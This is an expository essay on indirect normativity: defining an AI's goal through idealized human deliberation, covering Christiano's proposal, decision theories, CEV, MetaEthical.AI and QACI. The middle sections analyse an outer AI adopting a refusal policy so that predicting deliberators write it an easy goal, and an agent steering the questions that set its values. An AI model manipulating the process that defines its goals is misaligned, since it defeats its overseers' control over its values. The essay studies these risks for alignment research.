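Here d is the default value, and we assume the deliberation's output is always readable if it stops. U then has exactly one value, whether or not anyone can find it. Turing's result rules out a general method for calculating such quantities. If we change any program so that it outputs 1 when it halts, and set d to 0, then U is 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who could always calculate U could therefore always tell whether a program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

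A step limit makes U computable in principle, because the calculation always finishes. Anyone with a big enough computer can run the deliberation for N steps, read the output if it has stopped, and use d if it hasn't.

If the deliberation would eventually stop, a large enough step limit N gives the same result as no limit. But the designer has no general way to work out how large N must be. If a method could find, for any program, an N within which the program halts if it ever does, one could run the program for N steps and see whether it halts, which would again be a perfect checker.

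Ann faces the same restriction inside the room. T cannot warn her about every program that will never finish, but it can return control to her after a number of steps that she chooses. She then has to decide whether to restart a slow program with a higher limit.

An outer AI that acts on probabilities doesn't need a general method if it has a reasonable estimate of the chance that the deliberation stops. It also needs to know what follows if the deliberation doesn't stop, which depends on d.

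### How the default value affects the AI's choices

Suppose the deliberation returns a utility function, and the outer AI assigns probability p to the deliberation stopping. The AI is choosing between actions A and B, which will score 0.8 and 0.6 respectively if the deliberation stops.

The simplest default gives every action the same score d. The expected utilities are then:

E[A] = 0.8p + d(1 − p)

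E[B] = 0.6p + d(1 − p)

Action A leads by 0.2p whatever the default d is. A constant default therefore never changes the ranking, and the AI acts as though the deliberation were certain to stop, even if p is only 0.001. If p is 0, all actions tie and the AI has no basis for choosing between them.

A designer might find that unsatisfactory and want the AI to be cautious if the deliberation fails. Say that A is a drastic reform and B leaves things as they are. The designer writes a default that gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1. Now the expected utilities are:

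E[A] = 0.8p

E[B] = 0.6p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.4p

The AI chooses B when 1 − 0.4p is greater than 0.8p, that is, when p is below 5/6. At p = 0.9 it chooses A, by 0.72 to 0.64. At p = 0.8 it chooses B, by 0.68 to 0.64, although it thinks the deliberation will probably stop and is sure the result would favour A.

The default has this much influence because its utilities for the two actions differ by 1, while the deliberators' utilities differ by only 0.2. In general, if A leads by h when the deliberation stops and B leads by g under the default, B wins when p is below g/(g + h). With a default that puts B ahead by just 0.01, B wins only if p is below about 0.048. A designer who wants the default to matter only when the deliberation has almost certainly failed can therefore make the differences between actions under the default small. But the designer has to choose how small without knowing h, because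 h depends on the utility function the deliberators supply.

All of this assumes that p is the same for A and B. This is reasonable if the deliberators ignore the outer AI and return a utility function. It is much less safe if they return a single number that the AI tries to make high, because the AI may be able to affect whether they finish, for example if they simulate the AI and respond to what it does.

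In that case even a constant default matters. With a default of 0.5, an AI that expects the deliberators to return 0.3 would prefer them never to stop. Lowering the default to 0 removes this incentive but gives the AI a reason to hurry them. Suppose it could get them either to return 0.6 for certain or to think longer, with a 50% chance of returning 0.9 and a 50% chance of never stopping. With a default of 0, the longer deliberation is worth 0.45, so the AI prefers the quick one. With a default of 0.5, the longer deliberation is worth 0.7, so the AI prefers it.

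### "Stop when they have got it right"

To avoid these difficulties, a designer might replace the votes and waiting periods with the rule "stop when they have got it right". Philosophers have discussed a similar move in accounts of colour and value. One account holds that something is red if and only if it would look red to normal people in normal conditions. This is informative only if we can say what those conditions are.

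Pettit (1999), in *A Theory of Normal and Ideal Conditions*, warns against defining favourable conditions as whatever conditions would yield the right answer. Red things do look red in whatever conditions make people right about red, but this doesn't explain what red is or help anyone decide whether a particular tomato is red. It is equally true that a number is prime if and only if Ann would call it prime in conditions that make her right about primes.

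The rule "stop when they have got it right" fails in the same way. If there is a right answer independent of the deliberation, the designer needs a way to recognize it. For some problems that is easy. If Ann is factoring a large number, the rule could be to stop when she has two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is that number. That test works because it doesn't refer to being right. Nobody has a comparable test for an answer about what is valuable.

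If the right answer is instead defined as whatever the deliberation returns, the rule is circular. Ann's view when the deliberation stops is right by definition, whether it stops in year 100 or year 200. Both dates satisfy the rule, so it doesn't determine when to stop.

The rule "stop when Ann thinks she has got it right" avoids circularity, because whether she thinks so is a fact about her that the definition can refer to without specifying the right answer. But nothing guarantees that she is right, and her approval of her own views is weak evidence that she is, for the reasons Carlsmith gives in *On the limits of idealized values*.

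More careful wording can have the same problem. A designer who writes "stop when nothing is distorting their judgement" or "stop when their views have converged adequately" still has to say what counts as a distortion, or as adequate, without referring to the right answer. Pettit's own approach starts from how people deal with disagreement. If two people see the same cloth as different colours, they look for something that could explain why, such as coloured lighting, and discount the view it affected.

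A designer could borrow this by having two groups work separately, compare their answers, and stop only after they have traced each disagreement to something both accept as a fault, such as a document that one group had not read. The groups can fail this test, and they may never pass it if some disagreements don't come from any fault, so the designer would still need an overall time limit.

### Results that settle without an announcement

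A result can also become final without anyone declaring it final. In *Trial and error predicates and the solution to a problem of Mostowski* (1965), the philosopher Hilary Putnam asked what happens if a decision procedure may "change its mind" any finite number of times. His machine prints a finite series of yeses and noes, and the last one counts, but an observer can't tell that it is the last. E. Mark Gold's "Limiting recursion", in the same issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, studied the same kind of computation. Such a machine can even answer whether a program halts, by printing "no", running the program, and printing "yes" if it halts. In the same way, a machine can find U by printing d and replacing it if the deliberation stops. A designer could therefore drop the signal and define Ann's result as whatever her file contains once it stops changing for good. She couldn't end the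 deliberation too early on a bad day, and a faction would have no signal to seize, though it could still win by controlling the file forever. But Ann could never confirm that her answer was final, and if her drafts repeated in a cycle forever, there would be no answer. The designer could add a default for that case, but even a trial-and-error machine can't determine in every case whether the default applies.

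## Should the output be a single number or a utility function?

Before the deliberation begins, the designer has to decide what kind of answer RESULT will contain when Ann types DONE. Most examples so far have used either a number, such as 0.8, or a utility function, and these lead to quite different goals.

Nobody can write a utility function u without a domain, which is the list of outcomes that the function covers. The outer AI scores an action a by its expected utility over the outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on that might follow it:

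E[u | a] = P(o₁ | a)·u(o₁) + P(o₂ | a)·u(o₂) + …

A utility value is a single number that comes from a computation with no parameters. The expression 7 × x has a parameter, so it has no value until someone supplies x. Christiano's U is like 7 × 6, which needs no further input, although U would take vastly longer to compute. The outer AI scores an action a by E[U | a], the value it expects U to have if it takes that action.

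People often call both the single number and the function a utility function. Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the 2012 LessWrong discussion of Christiano's proposal, suggested the phrase "utility value" to distinguish them. Christiano later described the proposal as an attempt to define a utility function precisely by giving code that would output the utility value if someone ran it for a very long time.

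### Making a fixed calculation depend on the AI

Suppose Ann thinks for a century, concludes that the world is going fairly well and writes 0.8. U is then 0.8 whatever the outer AI does, so every action ties and the AI has no goal.

To give it one, she could write a program on T that simulates the world with the outer AI in it, finds what fraction of sick people the AI cures, and saves that fraction to RESULT. The calculation still has no parameters, because she has copied the AI's program into it. The real AI's decision also determines what the copy does, since both run the same program on the same inputs. If that program cures 90% of sick people, U is 0.9.

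This roundabout method saves the designer from having to state a domain, as they would for a utility function. The domain of a utility function might be all possible arrangements of atoms over time. If physicists later adopt a theory based on something more fundamental than atoms, the outer AI has to translate the old domain into the new theory, and different translations may give different goals. The designer could instead choose a list of facts about people, such as how many are alive and how healthy they are, but the function would then ignore every fact left off the list.

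If the output is a utility value, the designer doesn't have to write a list. Ann still needs a way to describe the worlds she is comparing, but she can choose it after a century of thought, and the outer AI doesn't have to use the same one. However, she has to understand the AI and its surroundings well enough to simulate them.

| | Utility function | Utility value |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer must fix | A domain and a way to write functions on it | A way to read one number |
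| What the deliberators must do | Score every outcome in the domain | Work out what the AI would do to the world, and score that |
| What the outer AI must predict | The outcomes of its actions, and their scores | The result of a calculation that includes the AI itself |
| If the deliberators ignore the AI | They can still score the outcomes | Every action ties |

(Either way, the designer should also fix a range such as 0 to 1, or one enormous number could outweigh everything else.)

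### The 2012 exchange

The dispute about the two outputs began in the comments on *formalizing value extrapolation*, where Christiano remarked that the process would probably output only a number rather than a goal specification.

Wei Dai, another participant, thought this was a nice answer to the question of what the domain should be, but he saw a danger that the AI might use "acausal control", meaning influence that doesn't work through cause and effect. If the deliberators predict how the AI will behave and respond to their prediction, the AI can affect their decision by being the kind of AI that behaves in a certain way. It might lead them to output a definition that is easy to maximize. He later added that this danger seemed a pretty strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole, whatever kind of object the deliberators output.

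Nesov answered that the outer AI doesn't control the deliberation if the deliberators don't listen to it. He compared this to keeping an AI in a box, but in reverse, because the people inside have to keep the AI out. He thought the deliberation should take no input and return its result blindly. He also thought the deliberators should not run the outer AI inside their simulated world, but he didn't count this as an additional problem because they should avoid running any dangerous AI there.

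Christiano partly agreed. He wrote that once the deliberators are powerful enough, they do let the AI in, because this is how they control it, and that defining a utility function that invokes the AI is no different. This puzzled Nesov at first. He thought the deliberators only have to show the AI where to find its goal, because they exist inside its goal definition and their decisions determine its values.

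Wei Dai then asked Nesov to compare two cases. In the first, the deliberators output a definition U′ and the outer AI maximizes it. In the second, they run U′ themselves and the outer AI maximizes the number that the whole simulation returns. The AI seems to maximize the same thing in both cases.

In reply, Nesov distinguished the utility value from the choice of its definition. The AI is supposed to control the value, but for safety it shouldn't control the researchers who write the definition. If Ann writes "the fraction of sick people whom the outer AI cures", the AI should be able to raise that fraction, but not to affect whether she writes about cures or about something easier, such as the fraction of mornings on which the sun rises.

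Wei Dai suggested that Christiano saw this separation as a sensible precaution, which the deliberators might drop once they understood enough theory. They could then choose safely among different definitions by partly simulating the outer AI or reasoning about what it would do under each one. Nesov accepted the point.

I think Wei Dai was right that a utility function doesn't remove the danger, since deliberators can choose a function in response to the AI just as easily as they can choose a number. But the kind of output affects which remedies are available. Ann can write a utility function, or the text of a definition like the one about cures, without knowing anything about how the AI will respond. If she has to output a bare number, she must take the AI into account, because otherwise the number gives it no reason to do anything.

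### When refusing pays

To illustrate the danger, suppose the deliberators can write a demanding goal, such as curing most diseases, or an easy one, such as leaving one island alone. The outer AI can cooperate with the demanding goal or refuse to work on it.

If the AI cooperates, it scores 0.7 on the demanding goal, because some diseases are very hard to cure. If it refuses, it scores only 0.1. The AI can fully satisfy the easy goal and score 1.0. The deliberators themselves value a cooperative AI with the demanding goal at 0.9, an AI with the easy goal at 0.2, and an AI that refuses the demanding goal at 0. If they are sure the AI would refuse the demanding goal, they therefore prefer to write the easy one.

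| The AI's policy | Score if the deliberators predict it and respond | Score if they write the demanding goal blindly |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Refuse | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. An AI that treats its policy as determining the deliberators' choice compares 1.0 with 0.7 and refuses. It never has to carry out the refusal, because the deliberators predict it and write the easy goal. If they write the goal without predicting the AI's policy, the same AI compares 0.1 with 0.7 and cooperates.

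Real predictions would be less reliable. Say that the deliberators predict the AI's policy correctly with probability q, and write the goal that suits their prediction. Then:

E[cooperate] = 0.7q + 1.0(1 − q) = 1 − 0.3q

E[refuse] = 1.0q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.9q

Refusing is better when q is above 0.75. Deliberators who reason about AIs only in general terms and are right 60% of the time are fairly safe, because cooperating is then worth 0.82 and refusing only 0.64. The risk grows as their model of the AI improves.

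Perfect predictors could protect themselves by not giving in. If they respond to a predicted refusal by writing the easy goal with probability r and the demanding goal otherwise, refusing is worth 0.1 + 0.9r, which exceeds 0.7 only when r is above two thirds. In this example they can give in up to two thirds of the time, as long as the AI knows that they will stand firm the rest of the time.

### Which decision theories have the problem

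Whether the AI would refuse depends on its decision theory, which is its method for comparing choices given what it believes and wants.

Causal decision theory recommends the action that would cause the best results. The AI's action doesn't causally affect a hypothetical deliberation, so a causal AI treats the deliberators' choice as fixed, even if it doesn't know what they chose. Suppose it assigns probability m to their having written the demanding goal. Cooperating with that goal gains it 0.6 if they wrote it and makes no difference otherwise, so cooperating is better by 0.6m in expectation. The objection therefore fails for a causal AI that receives a utility function.

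However, an AI that uses causal decision theory can't use a single utility value to choose between actions. Its actions can't change the result of a mathematical calculation, any more than they can change 7 × 6, so they all tie, even if Ann has copied the AI's program into the calculation. The single number therefore works only with a decision theory that lets an AI treat the result of a calculation as depending on its choice. An AI with such a theory may also see a reason to influence deliberators who predict it.

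Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected results, given that the agent takes it. If the AI has not worked out which goal the deliberators wrote, refusing would be good evidence that they predicted a refusal and wrote the easy goal. With q at 0.9, refusing has an expected value of 0.91 and cooperating 0.73, so the AI refuses. If it knows for certain that they wrote the demanding goal, refusing can't be evidence that they wrote the easy one, so it cooperates. But an outer AI normally has to act before it knows which goal they wrote.

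Updateless decision theory recommends the policy that would have been best to choose before the AI learned which situation it is in. Wei Dai set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, using a thought experiment about a coin and a reliable predictor called Omega. The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

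An agent with the policy of paying ends up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, for an average of $5,050. An agent that wouldn't pay has $100 either way. The updateless agent therefore pays, even when it can see that the coin has landed heads. Similarly, an updateless outer AI with accurate deliberators might refuse even after learning that they had written the demanding goal. It would accept a score of 0.1 in that case because refusing gives a better score on average.

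The theory also defines blind deliberation more exactly. Wei Dai notes that an agent comparing its choices can ignore a program that never runs the agent's algorithm on the input in question and whose result is logically independent of the agent's output. Ann's deliberation is blind in this sense if nothing she writes depends, even indirectly, on what the AI would do.

If the deliberators do look, both sides can reason about policies. An AI whose policy is to refuse puts pressure on the deliberators, and deliberators whose policy is never to give in put pressure on the AI. Each side would like the other to treat its policy as fixed, and no accepted theory determines which of them should. (In a later LessWrong thread about threats from third parties, *an argument against indirect normativity*, a commenter wrote that nobody yet knew how to describe an equilibrium without blackmail.)

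### Keeping the AI out

Cutting off Ann's input isn't enough to make her deliberation blind, because she may remember how the designers planned to build the AI, and T is powerful enough to simulate it. Either Ann has to choose not to simulate the AI, or the designers have to restrict what she can run, which would also restrict her research.

Looking lets a deliberator check whether the AI will misread her definition, which is a good reason to take Christiano's answer seriously. Suppose there is a one in three chance of a misreading, which the deliberators value at 0. Otherwise the AI does what they want, which they value at 0.9 as before. Writing blindly is then worth 0.6. If they look, they can correct any misreading, but with probability x the AI's policy gets them to write the easy goal, which they value at 0.2. Looking is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.7x, which is more than 0.6 if x is below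 3/7, or about 43%. The deliberators could begin blind and look only once they had good evidence that x was small.

Researchers have also studied a more ordinary version of the problem, in which an AI causally affects the process that sets its values. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) considers agents that learn values during their development instead of starting with fixed ones. Such an agent might ask people only the questions whose answers would leave it with an easy goal. Armstrong worked out when this is an issue for some types of agents and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

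A designer could try to make the outer AI indifferent by deducting whatever it gains from an easy goal. In the example above, a deduction of 0.3 would leave it with 0.7 whether it refused or cooperated, and a slightly larger deduction would make cooperating better. The designer has to build the deduction into the definition, because if the deliberators set it themselves, the AI could adopt a policy of refusing until they dropped it. But this means choosing the deduction without knowing what either goal will be.

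### Scoring actions instead of worlds

The usual alternative to a single number is a function that scores possible worlds. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano instead suggests scoring the AI's possible actions by his idealized judgement. U′(a) is how good he would judge action a to be after reflecting, and the AI takes the action with the highest expected U′.

This also makes the domain much easier to state. If the AI's only action is to send a 1,000-bit message, the domain is the set of all strings of 1,000 zeros and ones. The designer can define these 2^1000 strings in a few words, without a theory of physics. QACI's later formula has a similar domain, since it scores the single action that the AI outputs. Christiano adds that actions are "close to home", while possible worlds are so complex and massive that people might have to think for a very long time and become very different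 to judge them.

His second reason was that, to use a function over worlds, the AI needs a probability distribution over worlds and a definition of what it means for a world to follow from an action. Causal and evidential decision theory define this differently. With a function over actions, the designer can leave the choice of definition to the deliberators, because their judgement of an action already includes their view of what counts as its consequences.

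The deliberators do have to understand those consequences. Christiano doesn't think this is a big problem, because they only need to be as wise as the AI. If the AI would miss some obscure benefit of an action, that benefit can't affect its choice, so nothing is lost if the deliberators miss it too. He also thinks that judging today's actions is much easier than taking charge of the entire future.

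He was less sure that a powerful AI would work by scoring each action and taking the best. It might also have to decide what to think about and for how long, and a goal about worlds might help organize all its parts. He called this the best reason to study decision theory now, though a weaker one than people often assumed.

Scoring actions also makes it harder to keep the deliberation blind. If the action is to build a factory, Ann has to model the AI's policy to predict what it will do with the factory, and the AI may then have a reason to adopt a policy that affects her score. With a function over worlds, she could score a world with the factory in it and leave the AI to predict whether that world will come about. The problem is smaller if the AI sends one message and then shuts down, as Leake's plan requires, because Ann has no later choices to predict.

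### MetaEthical.AI: calculating the function from brains

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI produces a utility function without asking anyone to write one. The outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, which Ku posted in 2019, starts from mathematical models of the world and of the adult human brains in it. The method has four main steps:

1. For each brain, find the decision algorithm that best explains how the brain works. It has to match the brain's states and transitions, summarize them compactly, and interpret the person as coherent and rational.
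2. Work out what utility function that algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions, without unrelated changes to its values. The full version simulates every possible continuation of the person. Each one counts for more if it is likely, makes good decisions and remains close to the original person.
3. Translate each function from the brain's own concepts into the things in the world that they refer to, so that different people's functions are about the same things.
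4. Combine them with a social welfare function, a rule that turns many people's utilities into one overall ranking. Ku compares the result to a centre of gravity.

The second step depends on what Ku calls higher-order utility functions, which concern what to value or how to decide. If someone comes to value honesty because their own standards for choosing values support it, Ku counts the change, but treats it as a distortion if it came from noise, bias or mere association.

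Ku sees this as an advantage over Christiano's proposal. A simulation of a whole person includes their biases as well as their reasoning, and the strange surroundings may make both worse. A commenter on a later summary of the project preferred Christiano's version because it depends on fewer claims about the nature of ethics. The disagreement is hard to settle in general. Ku's account of good reasoning about values removes a source of error if it is right, but if it is wrong, nobody inside the procedure can correct it, whereas Ann could notice a mistake in her own theory of ethics and change her mind.

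A commenter pointed out that the 2019 version returned an ordering of outcomes but not real-numbered utilities. An ordering can rank the best outcome above a middling one and the middling one above the worst, but it doesn't determine whether the middling outcome is better than a 50% chance each of the best and the worst. Utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for the best, middling and worst outcomes fit the ordering, and so do 1, 0.1 and 0. The gamble is worth 0.5 in both cases, so it is worse than the middling outcome under the first set of utilities and better under the second.

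Ku agreed that the functions would have to cover lotteries, which are gambles over outcomes, as well as the outcomes themselves. One person's preferences over lotteries show where each outcome falls between her best and her worst. If the worst has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, and she is indifferent between the middling outcome and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has utility 0.7. A compromise between two people also requires putting their utilities on the same scale, which lotteries don't do.

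The commenter also noticed that the compromise depends on how finely the list divides the outcomes. Measure the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders, and take three people who rank outcomes A, B and C:

- Person 1: A, then B, then C
- Person 2: B, then A, then C
- Person 3: A, then C, then B

Person 1 is at a distance of 1 from each of the others. If we split A into two outcomes that everyone considers equally good, perhaps because they differ only in the colour of one door, person 1's distance from person 2 rises to 2, because they disagree about how B compares with each version of A. Person 1's distance from person 3 is still 1. A compromise based on these distances can therefore change even though nobody's values have changed.

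Ku said that the initial version assumed the list of possible worlds was given, perhaps by an oracle or by the AI's own model. MetaEthical.AI therefore needs a way to specify that list, a problem that Christiano's single number was meant to avoid.

### Could any utility function be acceptable?

A different objection is that no function would adequately describe what people value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes the widespread assumption that a utility function describes human preferences well, and the idea that an AI for many people should satisfy their combined preferences. This is a more serious problem for Ku, who looks for a utility function in each brain, than for Christiano, whose deliberators don't have to describe their own psychology. On Wei Dai's reading, their definition doesn't even have to describe their values, as long as it causes the outer AI to turn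 itself into one that serves them.

Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, makes an argument that applies to both. Philosophers have proved that some sets of plausible ethical principles can't all be true of one complete ranking. He describes a simple theorem of this kind by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The following numbers show how it works, with welfare above 0 for any life worth living:

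| Population | People | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 each |
| A+ | The same 100, and m others | 101 each for the 100, and 1 each for the others |
| B | 100 + m | 2 each |
| C | 100 + m | 3 each |

Four principles compare these populations in a circle:

1. A+ is at least as good as A, because it makes the existing people better off and adds only lives worth living.
2. B is at least as good as A+ if m is large enough, because it removes great inequality at a cost to relatively few people.
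3. C is better than B, because the two are the same size, each is perfectly equal, and everyone in C is better off.
4. A is at least as good as C, because some very happy population is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. We assume that A is happy enough to qualify.

The first three principles imply that C is better than A, which contradicts the fourth. A utility function ranks all populations by giving each one a number, so it must violate at least one principle. Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense.

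He considers the reply that an AI could learn its objective from people instead of receiving it from a programmer. This doesn't help if the AI still learns a complete ranking. Likewise, however long Ann deliberates, any utility function she returns will violate one of the four principles.

But she may discover that one of them is false. Some philosophers already reject the fourth and accept that a large enough population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI at present, because people are so uncertain and disagree so much. That is a strong argument against a designer choosing today, but a weaker one against leaving the choice to a deliberation meant to reduce this uncertainty. If Ann is still torn at the end, though, requiring a utility function as output would force her to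 pick a principle to violate.

A single number doesn't avoid the theorem. The outer AI can prefer one policy to another only if Ann's calculation gives them different scores, so the calculation still ranks the policies and therefore the populations they would lead to. Ann only has to rank the populations the AI could bring about, so no contradiction would arise if it could produce A or A+ but never B or C. However, Eckersley warns that small decisions can still violate principles that people care about. An AI that shaped the long-term future could also probably choose among all four populations.

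A separate group of impossibility theorems concerns combining different people's preferences. The best known, by the economist Kenneth Arrow, concerns elections in which voters submit only rankings. Eckersley thinks it may not apply to AI systems, which might be able to compare how strongly different people care. Such comparisons would help with Ku's fourth step, but they wouldn't remove the conflict between the four principles, because that conflict can arise within one person's values.

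Eckersley's solution is to make the objective uncertain. One way to do this is with a partial order, which can leave two outcomes incomparable. Leaving only one comparison open isn't enough, because if Ann declares A and C incomparable but accepts the first three principles, those principles still imply that C is better. Eckersley proves that at least two of the principles in such a circle must remain uncertain.

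The other version assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them is 25% or more. With a circle of k principles, at least one has a probability of 1/k or more of being violated.

Eckersley conjectures that powerful AIs with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to disempower other agents. If Ann returned several utility functions with probabilities, an outer AI that maximizes expected utility would maximize their weighted average, which is itself a utility function and violates at least one of the principles. To get the benefit Eckersley conjectures, the AI would need a different decision rule. He suggests, for example, taking the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. For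 the AI to use such a rule, Ann would have to tell it how to make decisions as well as what to value.

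## Should the deliberation return source code?

A designer might ask Ann for source code, the text of a program that a computer can run, instead of a utility function. A utility function specifies what the outer AI should value, but leaves it with whatever decision rule its designer chose. If Ann concludes after a century that the rule is flawed, she can't express this in a list of scores, but she can write a program that contains both her values and a better way of acting on them.

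The outer AI could do three things with that text. It could call the text as a scoring program that takes an action or outcome and returns a number. It could switch itself off and run the program as its replacement. Or it could treat the text as a design and build what it describes, such as another AI or a system of government.

| Use of the text | What the outer AI still decides | Can anyone undo it? |
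|---|---|---|
| Scoring program | How to find and choose actions | Yes, if the definition lets someone swap the program |
| Replacement | Nothing | Only if the replacement allows it |
| Design | How to build it | Yes, until the thing it builds can resist |

The designer has to specify whether the outer AI should use the returned program to score actions or replace itself with that program. Suppose RESULT contains a short program that waits for a description of an action and then prints a score. This works well for scoring, but if the outer AI replaced itself with the program, it would wait forever for an input and would in effect have shut itself down.

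Programs that score actions are also easier to use before anyone knows the deliberation's result, because the outer AI can take a weighted average of each action's scores from the possible programs. It can't average two replacements, because a mixture of their source code probably wouldn't run, so it needs another rule until the result is known, such as keeping its options open.

### What Coherent Extrapolated Volition returns

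The best-known proposal for a deliberation that returns code is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, or CEV (Yudkowsky 2004). Under CEV, an AI would model people's minds and predict what they would agree on if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky called this process the "initial dynamic" because he meant it only as a first step.

Yudkowsky's most general statement of the task of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), among several he gave, is "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run." The code might replace CEV with a better method of extrapolating people's wishes, or it might be a design for something else, such as a legislative procedure or a constitution. It need not be any kind of AI.

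Yudkowsky (2004), in *Collective Volition*, a June mailing-list message, gave a reason for such a broad output. He wanted to ask what extrapolated humankind would *decide*, and treated what it would *want* as a special case. People don't behave like expected-utility maximizers, and they might have to decide which version of expected utility to use, for example whether it should allow infinite utilities. Restricting the output to a utility function settles part of that question in advance.

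Later summaries are narrower than the 2004 essay. According to a wiki page also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the initial dynamic would generate the AI's utility function. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI does what most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want it to do. A programmer working from the wiki page might write a decoding rule that rejects a constitution as unreadable, although the 2004 essay explicitly allows one.

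### Can the first process replace itself?

The deliberation can return source code, and Yudkowsky relied on this to correct the programmers' mistakes. They have to write a first process that works well enough to answer very complex questions, but they don't have to get it exactly right, because the people it extrapolates can rewrite or discard it. He wanted those people to be able to do this outright if they agreed strongly enough, without a compromise between the old process and the new one, because otherwise the first attempt would be too hard to change.

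For the same reason, Yudkowsky thought the first process shouldn't take any steps that later ones can't reverse. Some readers wanted an AI that would grant each person their own wish instead of looking for what humanity agrees on. He replied that a collective process can decide to switch to an individual one, but not the other way round, because separate individuals would have no way to redesign the rules that divide them. His argument is about which process should come first, and he left open which system would be better to live in.

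The extrapolated people could still choose something irreversible. Yudkowsky guessed that the successor would contain a bill of rights, which might bind every later system. He also saw a real possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refused to rule out such a vote in the code because he thought programmers who fix the outcome in advance are taking over the world themselves.

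If people's extrapolated wishes are against the whole scheme, the system either replaces itself with something that fits those wishes or shuts down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky treated this as part of the process working correctly, so he added no special clause for it.

Humanity might also agree on nothing. Yudkowsky would let the programmers try a few definitions of "want", for example by extrapolating further or changing the order of the steps, but they must not force an answer. If people's wishes remain too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt must fail visibly and safely, with shutdown as the default value.

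Both kinds of shutdown depend on the process detecting that something is wrong. If the programmers have modelled people badly, the simulated people may approve of a scheme that real people would reject. A check for this error has to come from outside the extrapolation.

### The last judge

Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI starts and return only a yes or no. He was unsure whether a finished theory would require one. The judge may veto the whole outcome but can't edit it, so a judge who objects to only one law must either accept that law or stop the AI.

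The veto also expires. Yudkowsky thought the programmers must eventually set the AI irrevocably in motion and have no further special role. A judge who approves a replacement program and later regrets it cannot bring the old one back.

His main worry was that the judge would reject a good future. He compared the judge to an American of 1800 who sees the America of 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. He was certain that something about a good future would horrify people today.

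A veto can also let the judge steer the outcome if the programmers keep trying again. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 16 chance of producing a result that suits the judge personally. A judge who vetoes everything else gets such a result 6% of the time with one attempt, 18% with three, and 64% with sixteen. Yudkowsky thought the programmers should be allowed at least three tries, which he equated to about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). But he wanted them to rethink their whole strategy as soon as the first try failed, and he called anyone who needed more than three incompetent.

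Some later versions give the off switch to an extrapolated person instead of a living one. *The proposal to add a last judge to an AI*, a forum post, objects that a successful implementation hands the switch to whatever mind the extrapolation yields. This is a serious problem if the same method produces both the judge and the outcome, because an error in the method could make the outcome worse and the judge more willing to accept it. A living judge avoids this problem but is as easily shocked as Yudkowsky feared.

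### How QACI evaluates an answer

QACI, which chains together week-long intervals of one user's work, requires a scoring program as output and has an exact rule for recognizing one. Leake and Persson assume an evaluation function for each type of mathematical object. If a text is an expression in a fixed formal language and its value has the right type, the function returns a set containing that value. Otherwise, it returns the empty set. When the required type is a whole number, "2 + 3" gives {5}, while "2 +" gives the empty set because it is incomplete, and "1/2" gives the empty set because its value is not a whole number.

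QACI's final output must be a function that gives every possible action a score. The actions are a finite list of strings, each of which might be a command for a computer to execute. Strictly speaking, the user's text describes a rule that takes background information, such as where the original question is, and returns the scoring function. The user needs that information to write an answer that calls the procedure again with a new question for another week of work.

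Such an expression doesn't have to be a program anyone could run. The user might write "if this conjecture is true, ask the next user question A, and otherwise question B". The expression has a definite value even if nobody can prove the conjecture, so Leake describes the users as having access to a mathematical oracle. The outer AI still has to guess the answer, as it does with the rest of the definition.

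If a text fails the evaluation, the definition ignores it and uses the other candidates. There are other candidates because the definition considers many hypotheses about where the answer is, and therefore produces a weighted list of texts. Suppose that the list has three entries:

| Candidate | Weight | Value | Weight after evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scoring function with a missing bracket | 0.5 | None | 0 |
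| The expression "4/5" | 0.3 | A number, so the wrong type | 0 |
| A complete scoring function | 0.2 | A scoring function | 1 |

The definition discards the first two and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. The candidate with the least weight then determines the result, because the most likely answer contained a typing error. If no candidate is valid, that hypothesis adds nothing to any action's score.

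This rule prevents a broken program from reaching the outer AI, but it checks only the type, so a function that gives the highest score to the worst action would still pass.

Having the users return only a scoring program also doesn't limit what the outer AI can build with it. QACI's AI stops after a single action, and Leake expects that action to build and launch a better AI. If the plan works, the new AI takes over, with whatever decision theory the first AI gave it.

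### Insulated goal-programs

In an earlier idea of Leake's, the outer AI's goal is to run a particular program, called an insulated goal-program, without altering it. The program might contain simulated researchers who work out what a good world would be, or a whole simulated civilization in which people live well. In the strictest version, it takes no input and always runs the same way, so nothing the outer AI does can change what happens inside it. Its inhabitants don't have to defend themselves against the outer AI, which has no reason to run a different program.

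An AI that cares only about running one program would turn everything it could reach, including the Earth, into computers to run it. Leake accepted this, hoping that people, or at least their values, would survive inside the program.

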